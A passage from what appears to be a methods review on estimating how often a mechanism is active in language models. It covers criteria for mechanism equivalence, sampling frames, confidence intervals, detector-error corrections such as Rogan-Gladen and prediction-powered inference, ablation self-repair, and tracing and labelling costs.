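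Chen and colleagues have some evidence that name order matters. They found a chain of three edges that chose the right name on 86.7% of IOI prompts by itself. When they banned all three edges, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on prompts that mixed the two name orders, but it did find working circuits for each order separately. So some circuits that work for one order do not work for both, although these may not be the circuits the model normally uses.

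### Five rules for calling two mechanisms the same

From strict to loose, the main options are:

1. **Same edges.** Two prompts share a mechanism if their graphs contain the same edges, or overlap by more than a set amount. This is easy to compute, but redrawing the prompts can split one mechanism into several. It also cannot compare models, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out.
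2. **Same signals.** The same information passes between the steps, even if different edges carry it. This rule separates the two name orders in GPT-2 Small.
3. **Same supernode roles.** The graphs contain the same steps in the same order, even if one uses Texas features and the other California features.
4. **Mutual transfer.** Each prompt group's circuit passes the transfer test on the other group's prompts.
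5. **Same input-output rule.** The model's answers follow the same rule on both prompts, however it computes them.

The order is approximate. A model can use the same edges to carry different signals on two prompts, so the prompts could satisfy the first rule but not the second. ACC++ compares edges and signals together, which is stricter than either rule alone.

The last rule is too loose for counting mechanisms. It would count the two-step route to "Austin" and a memorised shortcut as one mechanism, because both give the same answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

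In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a more formal rule, under which two explanations are the same if every model that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, then check whether the two models can be told apart by the variants' internal vectors. A score near 1 means that the models cannot be told apart.

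Sun and Toneva tried their method on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. So even when the algorithms are known, someone must decide whether two ways of sorting are one mechanism or two. The method compares whole models and would need adapting to compare prompts.

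### The same 100 graphs under each rule

Suppose a researcher traces a graph for each of 100 IOI prompts, 50 with each name order. In 90 of the graphs, 45 for each order, the model finds the recipient and copies the recipient's name, though the signals that identify the recipient differ between the two orders. On six of the other prompts, the model gets the right name only because it favours that name, and on the last four it gets the wrong name. No two graphs have the same set of edges, but the circuit for each name order works well on prompts with the other order.

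| Rule | Mechanisms for the correct answers and their prevalence |
|---|---|
| Same edges, exact match | 90 or more, at 1% each |
| Same signals | Two at 45% each, plus the name preference at 6% |
| Same supernode roles | One at 90%, plus the name preference at 6% |
| Mutual transfer | One at 90%, plus the name preference at 6% |
| Same input-output rule | One at 96% |

The right figure depends on its intended use. A researcher estimating how often the model identifies the recipient would use 90%, while one predicting how many prompts would be affected by blocking one of the two signals would use 45%.

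### A joint test

Researchers could find out whether such a case involves one mechanism or two by applying both sides' methods to the same prompts. For the two name orders in GPT-2 Small, the test would have three parts:

1. Trace every prompt with ACC++ and group the prompts by the signals they use.
2. Extract several circuits of equal size for each group, using fresh prompts each time. Compare edge-level transfer between groups with transfer between repeats in the same group. Equal sizes matter because larger circuits tend to transfer better.
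3. Take the signal that tells the name-copying head where to look, and replace it with the signal from a matching prompt in the other group. Check whether the head still finds the recipient, and compare the result with swaps inside a group.

The third part tests the computation that happens before the model has found its answer, which the late-layer swaps in Pythia probably did not test. Running the whole procedure on the two-rule transformers could check whether it detects a known difference.

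If transfer and signal swaps work as well between groups as within them, there is a strong case for one mechanism that is active on 90% of prompts. If both fail between groups, there are two mechanisms, each active on 45%. GPT-2 may well give a mixed result, because Rai and colleagues found that its circuits for the two orders transfer well in only one direction. If the circuits transfer but the signals do not, the estimate is 90% under the transfer rule and 45% under the signal rule.

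## Choosing prompts and correcting for detection errors

Even after researchers agree on when two prompts share a mechanism, their estimate of how often it is active can be wrong for two reasons. The prompts may not represent the ones researchers care about, and the detector may be wrong on some of them. Counting the prompts that use a mechanism is much like using an imperfect test to count the people who carry a virus, so standard tools from survey statistics and epidemiology can help with both problems.

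### Where the prompts come from

A sampling frame is the list or process from which a researcher draws a sample. A frequency estimated from that sample describes prompts in the frame, and applying it to other prompts requires an extra assumption. Researchers studying language models can choose from four main frames.

Templated prompts are the easiest to check, because the researcher knows the right answer and the expected middle step. In their capitals test, Patel and colleagues found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of 100 graphs. Every prompt used the same sentence pattern with a different city. The test had one question for each U.S. state, so Wyoming counted as much as California. Real questions would mention California far more often, and hardly anyone would word them this way.

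Researchers can draw prompts from a corpus that others can sample again, such as Wikipedia or web pages, but the topics depend on how they collect the text. For their 1,000 Wikipedia graphs, Patel and colleagues started with topic searches in six broad categories, including history and sport, then added random pages. They took at most five prompts from any article. The resulting prompts are varied, but their topics partly reflect the choice of searches. Encyclopedia sentences are also unlike most of what people type into a chatbot.

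Claims about a deployed model should be based on prompts sampled from its user traffic. Usually only the developer has access to this traffic, and privacy rules may limit what even the developer can examine. The mix of requests changes over time, so a frequency estimate should state when the prompts were collected. Many conversations are far longer than the hundred or so tokens on which tracing works well. A developer could count features over all its traffic but trace only the short messages, on which the model may use different mechanisms than on longer ones.

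The last option is to reuse existing graphs. Anyone can trace a prompt on the public website Neuronpedia, and users had generated over 7,000 graphs by August 2025, according to the review of circuit research by Lindsey and colleagues. This is a convenience sample. People may choose a prompt because they have read about the Dallas example or want to try a puzzle, and nobody knows how likely any given prompt was to be included. With 7,000 graphs, the sampling error would be at most about 1.2 percentage points, but the estimate would apply only to prompts that Neuronpedia users chose to trace, and few people are interested in that population. The collection is much more useful for finding mechanisms whose frequency can then be estimated on other prompts.

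*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* points out that researchers struggle to define the population of models they are studying, and that including prompts makes this harder. For a frequency in one model, a single sentence can be enough to define the population, such as "English first messages of under 100 tokens, sent to this model during one week in October". Readers can then judge how far the estimate is likely to generalize.

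### What filters remove

Filtering the prompts narrows the frame, often by more than the final percentage suggests. Suppose a filter keeps a share $k$ of the prompts, and the mechanism is active on a share $q$ of those. Nothing is known about the discarded prompts, so the prevalence over the whole frame could be anywhere in the range

$$kq \;\leq\; \text{prevalence} \;\leq\; kq + (1-k)$$

Zahedi and colleagues kept only the questions that Gemma-3-4B-it answered correctly, which left 25 of 46 U.S. questions. Even if the two-step route were active on all 25, its prevalence over the 46 could be anywhere from 54% to 100%, depending on the other 21. McDougall and colleagues found a figure of 80% for copy suppression, but their sample came from only 5% of completions, so the prevalence over the full text could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

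Keeping only correct answers also tends to inflate the estimate for mechanisms that help the model answer correctly. Suppose a mechanism is active on 500 of 1,000 questions, and the model answers 400 of those correctly but only 200 of the other 500. The mechanism is then active in 67% of the 600 correct answers, compared with 50% of all questions. A mechanism that usually causes mistakes would be underestimated, and one that always causes them would not be counted at all.

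Researchers use this filter because they often measure a mechanism's importance by how far the right answer's probability falls when they suppress it, and this drop is harder to interpret if the model was wrong to begin with. But Patel and colleagues measured the effect on both correct and incorrect answers, so researchers can report both.

Removing dull tokens has a similar drawback. The Wikipedia filters, for example, left out any prediction with a probability above 80%. That limit alone would have excluded the original Dallas prompt, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin" with 98% probability. A mechanism that works reliably should often produce confident predictions, so this filter could remove many of the prompts where the mechanism is active. Running the detector on a few hundred randomly chosen discarded positions would show how much the filter affects the estimate.

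### How precise a count is

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The usual formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly when the share is close to 0% or 100%. For 97 out of 100 it gives 93.7% to 100.3%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

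With $z = 1.96$, the interval for 97 out of 100 is 91.5% to 99.0%. The interval assumes the 100 questions are a random draw from a longer list of questions in the same form. It does not account for other wordings, other subjects or errors by the detector.

A count of zero still sets an upper limit on the prevalence. If the prevalence is $p$, the chance of finding no cases in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly $3/n$, so finding none in 300 prompts puts the prevalence below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 prompts with no cases. These limits hold only if the detector catches every active prompt. If it misses half of them, finding none in 300 only puts the prevalence below about 2%.

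These formulas assume that prompts are independent, but prompts from the same template tend to give the same result. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if prompts from one template are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always agree. With $m$ prompts per template, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

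For 100 prompts split evenly across 10 templates, with a within-template correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$. The 100 prompts give about as much information as $100/3.7 = 27$ independent ones. If 97% of them showed the mechanism, the Wilson interval would widen to roughly 83% to 99%.

Adding more cities to the same templates hardly helps. Even 1,000 prompts for each of the 10 templates would be equivalent to only about 33 independent prompts, while spreading the original 100 prompts over 50 templates would make them equivalent to 77. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but Wu and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 Small depend on the template, which suggests that the real value could be large. The capitals test by Patel and colleagues has essentially one template, so it can't be used to estimate this correlation.

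The same problem affects sentences from one article and messages from one user. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole templates, articles or users, not single prompts. Méloux and colleagues, who used the bootstrap to test the stability of circuits, warn that unstable single figures can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Resampling dependent prompts one at a time would make such figures look more stable than they are.

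### Sampling for rare mechanisms

A random sample may contain very few cases of a rare mechanism. Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the frame into groups, called strata, and sampling more heavily where cases are likely. If stratum $h$ makes up a known share $W_h$ of the frame, and the mechanism is active on a share $\hat p_h$ of the $n_h$ prompts sampled from it, then

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\, \hat p_h, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\, \frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

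Suppose 2% of user prompts are geography questions, and a researcher can afford 400 traces. A random sample would contain about eight geography questions. The researcher instead traces 200 geography questions and 200 other prompts, and finds the mechanism in 120 of the first group and one of the second. Its share of the traced prompts is 30%, but the correct estimate is

$$0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.005 = 1.7\%$$

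The standard error is 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.64 for a random sample of 400. Most of it comes from the prompts outside geography, which make up 98% of the traffic. The mechanism was active in only one of those traced, and that case supplies over a quarter of the estimate. It is easy to trace too many prompts of the kind where the mechanism is common. Tracing only 50 geography questions and 350 other prompts would lower the standard error to 0.39 points, if the same rates held.

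Reweighting gives the same answer and also works when the prompts don't fall into clear groups. Each prompt's weight is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability of selection. In the example, a geography question has a weight of $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$ and any other prompt has a weight of $0.98/0.5 = 1.96$. The weighted average over the 400 prompts is again 1.7%. Statisticians call this weighted average the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

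A single draw with a large weight can dominate the result. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) limits the weights when sampling interventions, and the same method would work for prompts. A fixed share $1-\alpha$ of the draws comes from the target distribution, and the researcher can draw the rest from cases they expect to be interesting. No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is about 1.43 when $\alpha = 0.3$.

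Targeted sampling is not always more efficient. Asiaee needed 131 targeted samples to confirm that a simplified network was at least 90% faithful to the original, compared with 64 using ordinary random sampling. Targeted sampling was more useful for finding failures. Weights also cannot correct for prompts that had no chance of selection, such as those a filter removed before sampling.

### Sensitivity and specificity

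Even a perfect sample gives the wrong frequency if the detector makes mistakes. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of prompts with an active mechanism that it marks as active. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of prompts without one that it marks as inactive. (This is broader than a feature's sensitivity to its concept.) If the true prevalence is $\theta$, the share of prompts that the detector marks is

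$$p = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta)$$

Specificity matters most for rare mechanisms. If a mechanism is active on 1% of prompts, a detector with perfect sensitivity and 95% specificity marks nearly 6% of all prompts, and about five out of six of those are false alarms.

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

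The correction divides by Youden's index, which is zero when the detector marks active and inactive prompts at the same rate. In that case, the correction is impossible.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is important to measure error rates well. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. A separate study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true prevalence could be close to zero. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating specificity with only 32 people known not to have HIV.

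*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) adds that the correction often produces negative estimates, and that treating the error rates as known exactly gives false confidence. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertain error rates, but according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

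Tests of mechanism detectors often lack known negatives. The capitals test has none, so it gives no estimate of the detector's specificity. Most prompts in user traffic probably don't involve a hidden state or country, so a researcher who ran the detector on that traffic would need to trace many of these prompts before correcting the count.

### Two-phase sampling

The prompts for those traces can come from the same sampling frame as the prompts for the count. In two-phase sampling, the researcher runs a quick detector on a large sample and a more reliable but slower one on a subsample. The quick detector could be a feature's activity, and the slower one could be a traced graph checked with an intervention.

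Suppose a feature fires on 12% of 100,000 prompts. The researcher traces a random 400 of them and treats the tracing result as correct:

| | Mechanism active | Mechanism inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Feature does not fire | 4 | 348 | 352 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The feature gives a false alarm on 20 prompts (5%) and a miss on four (1%). Its sensitivity is 28/32, or 87.5%, and its specificity is 348/368, or 94.6%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is therefore

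$$\frac{0.12 + 0.946 - 1}{0.875 + 0.946 - 1} = 8\%$$

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a simpler route. They start with the average prediction over the large sample and subtract the average error measured on the small one. If $f$ is the detector's output and $Y$ is the tracing result, both 0 or 1, then with $N$ prompts in the large sample and $n$ traced ones,

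$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - Y_j)$$

In the example, this is $12\% - (5\% - 1\%) = 8\%$. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regressions and other quantities, and tried it on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology.

The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f-Y)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

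The variance of the error is $0.06 - 0.04^2 = 0.0584$, and the variance of the detector's output is $0.12 \times 0.88 = 0.1056$. The interval is therefore 5.6% to 10.4%, compared with 5.3% to 10.7% from the 400 traced prompts alone. Running the detector on 100,000 prompts helped about as much as tracing another 100. A larger first phase would not help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 traces.

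### Getting more from the same traces

Other ways of combining these data give the same estimate of 8%, but with different precision:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature count with no correction | 12% | 11.8% to 12.2% |
| 400 traced prompts alone | 8% | 5.3% to 10.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8% | 5.2% to 10.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8% | 5.6% to 10.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 8% | 6.1% to 9.9% |
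| 200 traces where the feature fires, 200 where it does not | 8% | 6.5% to 9.5% |

The uncorrected count has by far the narrowest interval, but its estimate is off by half. The Rogan–Gladen interval is slightly wider than the one from tracing alone, even though it also uses the 100,000 detector results. This is because the method uses the traced prompts only to estimate the detector's error rates, and does not use the direct evidence that the mechanism was active in 8% of them.

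*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for a similar problem, in which a language model grades many answers and people check a few. It proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

The tuned version comes from *PPI++* (2023), which observes that plain prediction-powered inference can do worse than the labelled data alone if the predictions are poor. It reduces the influence of the detector by a factor $\lambda$:

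$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 uses only the traced prompts, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. In the example, the best value is about 0.57, which makes the estimate as precise as tracing 750 prompts. For yes-or-no outcomes, Chen, Lu and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no other method can have a smaller variance in large samples.

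Tuning is particularly important for rare mechanisms. Without tuning, the method helps only if the detector's errors vary less than the tracing results, which roughly means the detector's error rate must be below the mechanism's prevalence. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate meets this condition when the mechanism is active on 8% of prompts, but it would make the estimate much worse if the mechanism were active on 1%.

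Choosing which prompts to trace helps more than any of the corrections applied to a random 400. In the last row of the table, the researcher splits the prompts into those where the feature fires and those where it doesn't, and traces 200 from each group. At the same error rates, about 117 traces from the first group and two from the second would show the mechanism. Weighting the groups by 12% and 88% gives an estimate of 8%, with an interval of 6.5% to 9.5%. The interval is approximate because it rests partly on about two missed cases.

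All these methods require the researcher to fix the detector before looking at the traced prompts. If the researcher chooses the activation threshold that agrees best with those 400 traces, the measured errors will be too low. Dropping unreadable graphs is also a problem because the remaining traces are no longer a random sample. The resulting error could be large if the mechanism is more common in the unreadable graphs.

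### Error rates from another model or dataset

One advantage of Rogan–Gladen over prediction-powered inference is that it can use error rates from a separate study, even one with a very different prevalence, as the HIV survey did. This would save a lot of tracing, but Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates must also hold for the new data.

Error rates measured before a model update may not hold after it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies language models that grade successive versions of an AI agent, and finds that correcting with the previous version's error rates can make close comparisons worse. The correction divides every difference between versions by Youden's index, which also enlarges differences caused by changes in the grader's errors.

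The same thing could easily happen to a feature. Suppose that after a model update, the mechanism in the example is still active on 8% of prompts, but the feature's specificity has fallen by one percentage point. The feature now fires on 12.9% of prompts instead of 12%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 9.1%, which turns an apparent rise of 0.9 points into one of 1.1 points, although the true change is zero. Re-estimating the error rates on a new random set of traces for each version would avoid this.

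Error rates can also differ between groups of prompts. A Texas feature may be a reliable sign of the two-step route on geography questions but mostly produce false alarms in sports news. The researcher then needs separate error rates for each group. Edwards and colleagues recommend this whenever a test's accuracy depends on a variable that is also used in the weighting.

### What interpretability researchers have used

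No published count of a mechanism appears to have used Rogan–Gladen or prediction-powered inference. More basic statistical safeguards are also often missing. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or qualitative judgments, which raises concerns about cherry-picking.

Asiaee's work comes closest. It defines each result as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, then attaches a confidence interval. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data. For any score between 0 and 1, a margin of $\pm\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence needs

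$$n \geq \frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, or 738 for a margin of five percentage points.

This formula holds only if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who checks the result every 100 prompts and stops when it looks good will overstate the evidence. Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. In one test on IOI in GPT-2 Small, Asiaee copied the activations of a 13-head circuit from normal prompts into corrupted ones, which restored 97% of the normal behaviour on average. Confirming that the average was at least 90% took 102 samples using intervals that adapt to the variation in the data, and 1,875 using simpler intervals.

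These tools would be just as useful for counting mechanisms, because tracing is slow and researchers will want to stop early, but they do not correct for detector errors. Asiaee states that a precise estimate of a score does not show that the score measures the right thing.

### Interventions as a reference test

The worked example assumes the tracing result is correct. Researchers usually check a trace by suppressing the mechanism, and they count it as active if the answer changes. This is the best reference test available, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

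Suppressing an active mechanism may have little effect because other components compensate, a phenomenon called self-repair. McDougall and colleagues studied it on IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small by removing three heads that copy the right name to the output. Later heads partly compensated. Two heads that normally suppress copied names accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they had less to suppress. Others were backup heads, which contributed little in a normal run but made the right name more likely once the main heads were removed.

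*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found similar compensation beyond the name-copying heads. To measure how much a head compensates, the paper removes the main heads twice, once leaving that head free to respond and once holding it at its original activity. The difference in performance is the head's contribution. The paper's method for predicting these contributions agreed with the measurements, at least in direction, in 11 of 12 tests covering four types of heads.

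Suppose a mechanism adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Removing the mechanism also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1. If the detector requires a fall of at least 1.5, it marks the mechanism as inactive and leaves this prompt out of the count, even though the mechanism was the largest influence on the answer.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this opposition exists before anyone intervenes. They asked four models to judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened or reversed the signal in those neurons by degrees and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$. Over the normal range, it followed a straight line:

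$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the remaining strength of the signal. It is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the neuron has the value it would take for a matching statement with the opposite answer. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights, which pushed against the signal ($\gamma_r < 0$). The straight line supports their argument, because the response of a backup that switched on only when needed would stay flat and then rise. This result does not rule out backups elsewhere, since they tested only components whose output directly promotes or suppresses words for true and false.

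For counting, their most important point is that a standard intervention has a different strength on each prompt. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the original statement and $a'$ on the matching one, replacing it with a value $v$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}$$

Suppose $a$ is 4 and $a'$ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = 0$, which removes the signal exactly. If $a'$ is 2, setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -3$, far beyond the value for the opposite answer. A rule such as "active if zeroing the neuron lowers the score by at least 1" would therefore test the second prompt with a much stronger intervention. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the response levels off beyond $\lambda = -1$, so the straight line cannot be used to correct for such strong interventions.

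Strong interventions can also create false positives by forcing an answer or making the model write nonsense. Intervention strength made a large difference in Asiaee's tests on a small image classifier. One simplified version of the network matched the original 99% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, but only 69% of the time when that chance was 50%.

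Researchers can reduce these errors by keeping interventions within the range of values that occur naturally, repeating them at several strengths, and suppressing known backup components at the same time. They can label prompts with conflicting results "uncertain" and report the frequency as a range, counting those prompts as inactive for the lower bound and active for the upper bound.

The statistical interval does not account for any remaining reference error. In the worked example, if interventions miss one in five active prompts and give no false alarms, the true prevalence is 10% instead of 8%. If they miss one in three, it is 12%, which is above every corrected interval in the table.

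## What routine counting costs

A corrected count needs several hundred traced prompts, and comparing two models, or two versions of one model, needs that many for each. Researchers have to train the substitute model, trace the prompts, label the graphs, and check by intervention that the labelled features affect the output. Training is done once for each model, while the rest of the work grows with the number of prompts.

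### Training the substitute model

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how many hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU), it would take to train a transcoder like theirs for two open Google models. In this kind of transcoder, a feature can add to every later layer.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
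| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The second run needs 18 times as much compute. Its 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the model's longer vectors and extra layers account for the rest. Both figures are calculations that assume the GPUs run at half their top speed.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a transcoder of the same type, with about a million features, for Llama-3.2-1B took a measured 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. Training used only 300 million tokens, but the model's activations filled about 4 terabytes of disk space with compression and would have filled about 20 without it.

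Many studies skip this step by using published transcoders, as Patel and colleagues did for Gemma-2-2B. Researchers can also trace the model's own MLP neurons. To see what a transcoder adds, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small correction to their output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model built from transcoders did, but it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Across 13 published transcoders, nearly half of the active features in late layers were close copies of single neurons, so much of the training for those layers recovers units the model already has.

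Neurons do much worse than transcoder features at detecting narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a transcoder feature and a neuron that detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. When they checked the text that activated each one most strongly, they found that the feature was responding to the phrase itself for 75.6% of phrases, and the neuron for almost none.

Neurons also make labelling more expensive. Patel and colleagues had to keep about 150 neurons per graph to group roughly as many as they did from 45 transcoder features. Labelling costs rise with the number of units, so each neuron graph would cost roughly three times as much to label.

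### Tracing the prompts

Exact activation patching requires one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one more for each edge between the model's components. Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 of these edges.

| Method | Runs of the model per prompt | Runs for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 80,583 forward | About 81 million |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3,000 |
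| ACC++ | 1 forward | 1,000 |

ACC++ requires more computation than its single run of the model, because it then analyses the stored activations to find what caused each head's attention. Franco and colleagues needed 5 to 10 seconds per prompt on ordinary processors for their two small models, and about a minute per prompt on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, for Gemma-2-2B.

Building an attribution graph takes about one backward pass for each active feature. A 50-token prompt with a hundred active features per token therefore takes around 5,000 passes. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the number of features and makes each pass cover twice as many tokens, so the total computation rises at least fourfold. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes reduce it by starting from the output and tracing back only from the most influential features.

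In the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the pipeline that found 75 ACDC circuits by exact patching used about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly 10 per circuit. This average overstates the compute for one search, because about 289 of the hours went to choosing the pruning threshold, and single searches took between 80 seconds and 3.5 hours. But each search produced one circuit from 1,050 training examples, so the searches did not give the separate result for each prompt that a count needs.

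Gradients reduce the time needed to compute separate results. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, used them to score transcoder features on 2,000 prompts in about 24 hours, or 43 seconds per prompt, on one A40, a less powerful GPU. Disabling the features one at a time would have taken roughly 200 hours, or six minutes per prompt.

Faster methods can be less accurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a gradient method, at matched circuit sizes. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's. They point out that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the edges it keeps may not connect into a working circuit. Gradient methods have done well on other tasks, so a researcher would need to compare the two on a small sample before relying on the faster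 one.

### Labelling the graphs

Grouping the features of one graph by hand takes one to two researcher-hours. Patel and colleagues' pipeline has a language model describe and group the features instead. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for a dense graph of around 585. Processing the dense graph takes about 728,000 input tokens, mostly descriptions and examples of features.

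Spending the extra 55 cents adds few new groups. On 15 reference graphs, the pipeline formed an average of 7.1 groups from the 50 most influential features and 8.3 from all the features. Most of the additional features joined existing groups. The heavily pruned graph is therefore good value for a mechanism with strong features, though it may leave out a weak middle step.

Probe prompting, which groups features by their responses to test prompts, is slower. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) reports that a typical graph takes 2 to 5 minutes to process, plus 10 to 15 minutes on a small GPU to measure 40 features on five test prompts. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take 200 to 330 hours of machine time. Birardi also reviewed the test prompts by hand, which would take considerable time for 1,000 graphs.

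Labelling can take far longer than tracing, even when it is automated. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe about 51,000 signals, taken from 100 prompts in each of three models. This took around five days on four GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours. That is an average of 1.6 GPU-hours per prompt, nearly a hundred times the minute needed to trace a prompt in Gemma-2-2B.

Counting does not require all of those descriptions. Franco and colleagues found their clusters without using labels, so a researcher could label one typical circuit per cluster and still count every prompt.

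Describing fewer features also reduces the cost. In their pruning study, Chen and colleagues found that the cost of describing and evaluating features is proportional to the number of distinct features left across the dataset. They improved the ranking used for pruning by keeping features that matter mainly in combination with others. On IOI, 50 features per prompt chosen this way matched the model's predictions about as well as 75 chosen by simpler methods, which cuts the cost of labelling by a third. But circuits this small had a faithfulness of only 0.30 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.43 and 0.55 for circuits of 200 features. Even the larger circuits leave out about half of the behaviour, so a researcher who prunes heavily to reduce labelling costs may miss the mechanism.

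### Checking the effects

A causal check needs very little computing if the researcher knows which group to test. Suppressing each of seven groups at five strengths takes 35 runs per prompt. The check needs much more computing when any feature might be the important one, as in the search for planning.

Nainani and colleagues estimate that the search would take about 4.2 million tests per prompt for Gemma-2-2B, based on 26 layers, 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, although these numbers multiply to about 42 million. They reduce their estimate by a factor of about 10,000, to roughly 420 tests, by starting from the features that account for the next token and testing them in clusters of about 50.

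Checks can also take most of the computing time when tracing is fast. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) traced 5,000 Wikipedia passages in each of ten open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked connections by the size of the vectors they carry, which requires only one run per passage. For OLMo-13B, extracting the graphs took about 6 days on one GPU, and measuring how well they reproduced the model's predictions took about 66 days.

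This elevenfold gap depends on how thorough the checks were. Kervadec and colleagues tested each passage's graph at 26 sizes. If every size took equally long, testing one size would have taken about two and a half days, less than the extraction. Tracing would therefore take longer than validation in a count with one check per prompt, but validation would take longer if the checks were repeated at several strengths and pruning settings.

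### A budget for 1,000 prompts

The following budget covers 1,000 short prompts in Gemma-2-2B and assumes prices of $3 per GPU-hour and $50 per researcher-hour. Tracing takes one minute per prompt, and each of the 420 causal tests takes two seconds. With automatic labels, a person also groups 100 randomly chosen graphs by hand to measure the pipeline's errors.

| Cost | Labels by hand | Automatic labels |
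|---|---|---|
| Training the transcoder | $630 | $630 |
| Tracing | $50 | $50 |
| Labelling | $50,000–$100,000 | $50–$600 |
| Causal tests | $700 | $700 |
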